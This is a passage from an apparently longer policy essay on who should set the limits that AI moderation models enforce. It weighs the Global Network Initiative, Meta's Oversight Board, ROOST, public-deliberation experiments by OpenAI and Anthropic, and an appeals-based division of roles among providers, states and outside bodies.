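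The Global Network Initiative tries to do this for technology companies that receive government demands. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human-rights groups, academics and investors. Members promise to interpret demands narrowly, ask for them in writing and challenge unlawful ones, and independent assessors check their progress. Membership gives a company a reason to resist a ministry when it might not do so alone. But the public sees only summaries of the assessments, and secrecy laws can stop companies from telling assessors what they need to know. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left the group in 2013 because American surveillance orders prevented member companies from speaking openly even to their partners.

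The Oversight Board is more independent than most such bodies. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust that Meta doesn't control. The Board's decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms are binding, and it publishes its reasons. Meta must respond to its broader recommendations but need not follow them. No AI provider has given an outside body similar authority over the policies its model will enforce. In its 2026 study, the Board asks for less than that. It wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. Suzor argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that without these disclosures, the speech limits of repressive countries could restrict everyone. Suzor now sits on the Board and helped lead the study, so one of the standards used here comes from a member of a body being assessed.

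ROOST, the nonprofit that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, is well placed to judge the technical side but less suited to setting the limits. AI and gaming companies helped to fund it, and it has publicly argued that organisations should set their own rules. It could still develop shared test policies, such as the matched pairs about a referee and a minister, and publish how each classifier handles them.

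### Asking the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked ordinary people what rules AI should follow. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting those rules. One team, led by Andrew Konya, had Americans deliberate online about how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the resulting guidelines, as did at least 70% of every demographic group the team measured. The process took about two weeks and cost about $10,000. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rate its models' answers to contested questions, compared their views with its own rules, and changed some of the rules' wording.

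For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They cast more than 38,000 votes. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity. A model Anthropic trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories.

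These exercises show that the public can produce usable rules quickly and that a company can train a model on them. But each company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so the exercises aren't evidence that the public had any power. Majority support is also a poor test for a ceiling, whose main purpose is to protect people with unpopular views. A representative panel in a devout country, for example, might well vote to flag apostates.

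People living under censorship could hardly take part. Neither company offers its chatbot in China, and anyone who joined through a VPN would be giving an opinion on censorship over a connection the state may be watching. Those who did answer might hide their views out of fear, which is also why repressive states have poor data about their own citizens. Exiles can speak more freely and have lived under the rules, but nobody at home chose them as representatives, and the country may have changed since they left.

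### Dividing the work

| Candidate | Strongest point | Weakest point | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the model | Speakers have no say | Applying limits on its hosted service |
| Deployer's state | Represents speakers, if elections are free | Judges its own case | Narrow floors, with independent courts |
| Provider's home state | Can punish violations | Follows its own foreign policy | Blocking sales to the worst deployers |
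| EU platform law | Explanations and appeals | Protects users only in Europe | Ceilings on platforms |
| UN human-rights bodies | Public, widely accepted standard | Cannot enforce it | The standard for both kinds of limit |
| Mixed groups | Can be independent of deployers | Depend on company money and goodwill | Audits and appeals |
| Public panels | Ordinary people take part | Exclude people under censorship | Advice on disputed wording |

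No candidate meets all five criteria, but several have different weaknesses. A floor needs legal backing because it makes deployers flag posts against their will. Elected legislatures could define it, human-rights law could keep it narrow, and courts could hear complaints. Adding child abuse material to the floor might be fairly easy under this process, but adding extremism probably wouldn't be, so a provider would be wise to leave extremism out.

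A provider could set a ceiling by adopting the human-rights standard in its contracts and publishing how it interprets it. An outside body with secure funding could then review refusals and cases where the provider kept serving a customer despite complaints. Suppose the provider refuses the ministry that wants to find apostates, and mistakenly also refuses the exiles who ban praise for the government they fled. Both could appeal. The exiles would win by showing that their members joined voluntarily and can leave. The ministry would have to explain why a question about telling one's parents endangers anybody. A journalist or an exile group could complain on behalf of the apostates, who would take a serious risk by complaining themselves.

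This arrangement does much better on public reasons, independence and appeal than a provider acting alone. It also uses the provider's technical knowledge without giving the provider the final decision. It is still weak on representation, since the apostates would depend on advocates they never chose. The provider might also refuse to obey the outside body when a large contract was at stake, unless it had committed in advance to following the body's decisions, as Meta did for individual posts.

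It would also not cover downloaded models, since someone whose post was deleted would have no provider to complain to and could appeal only to the country's own courts.
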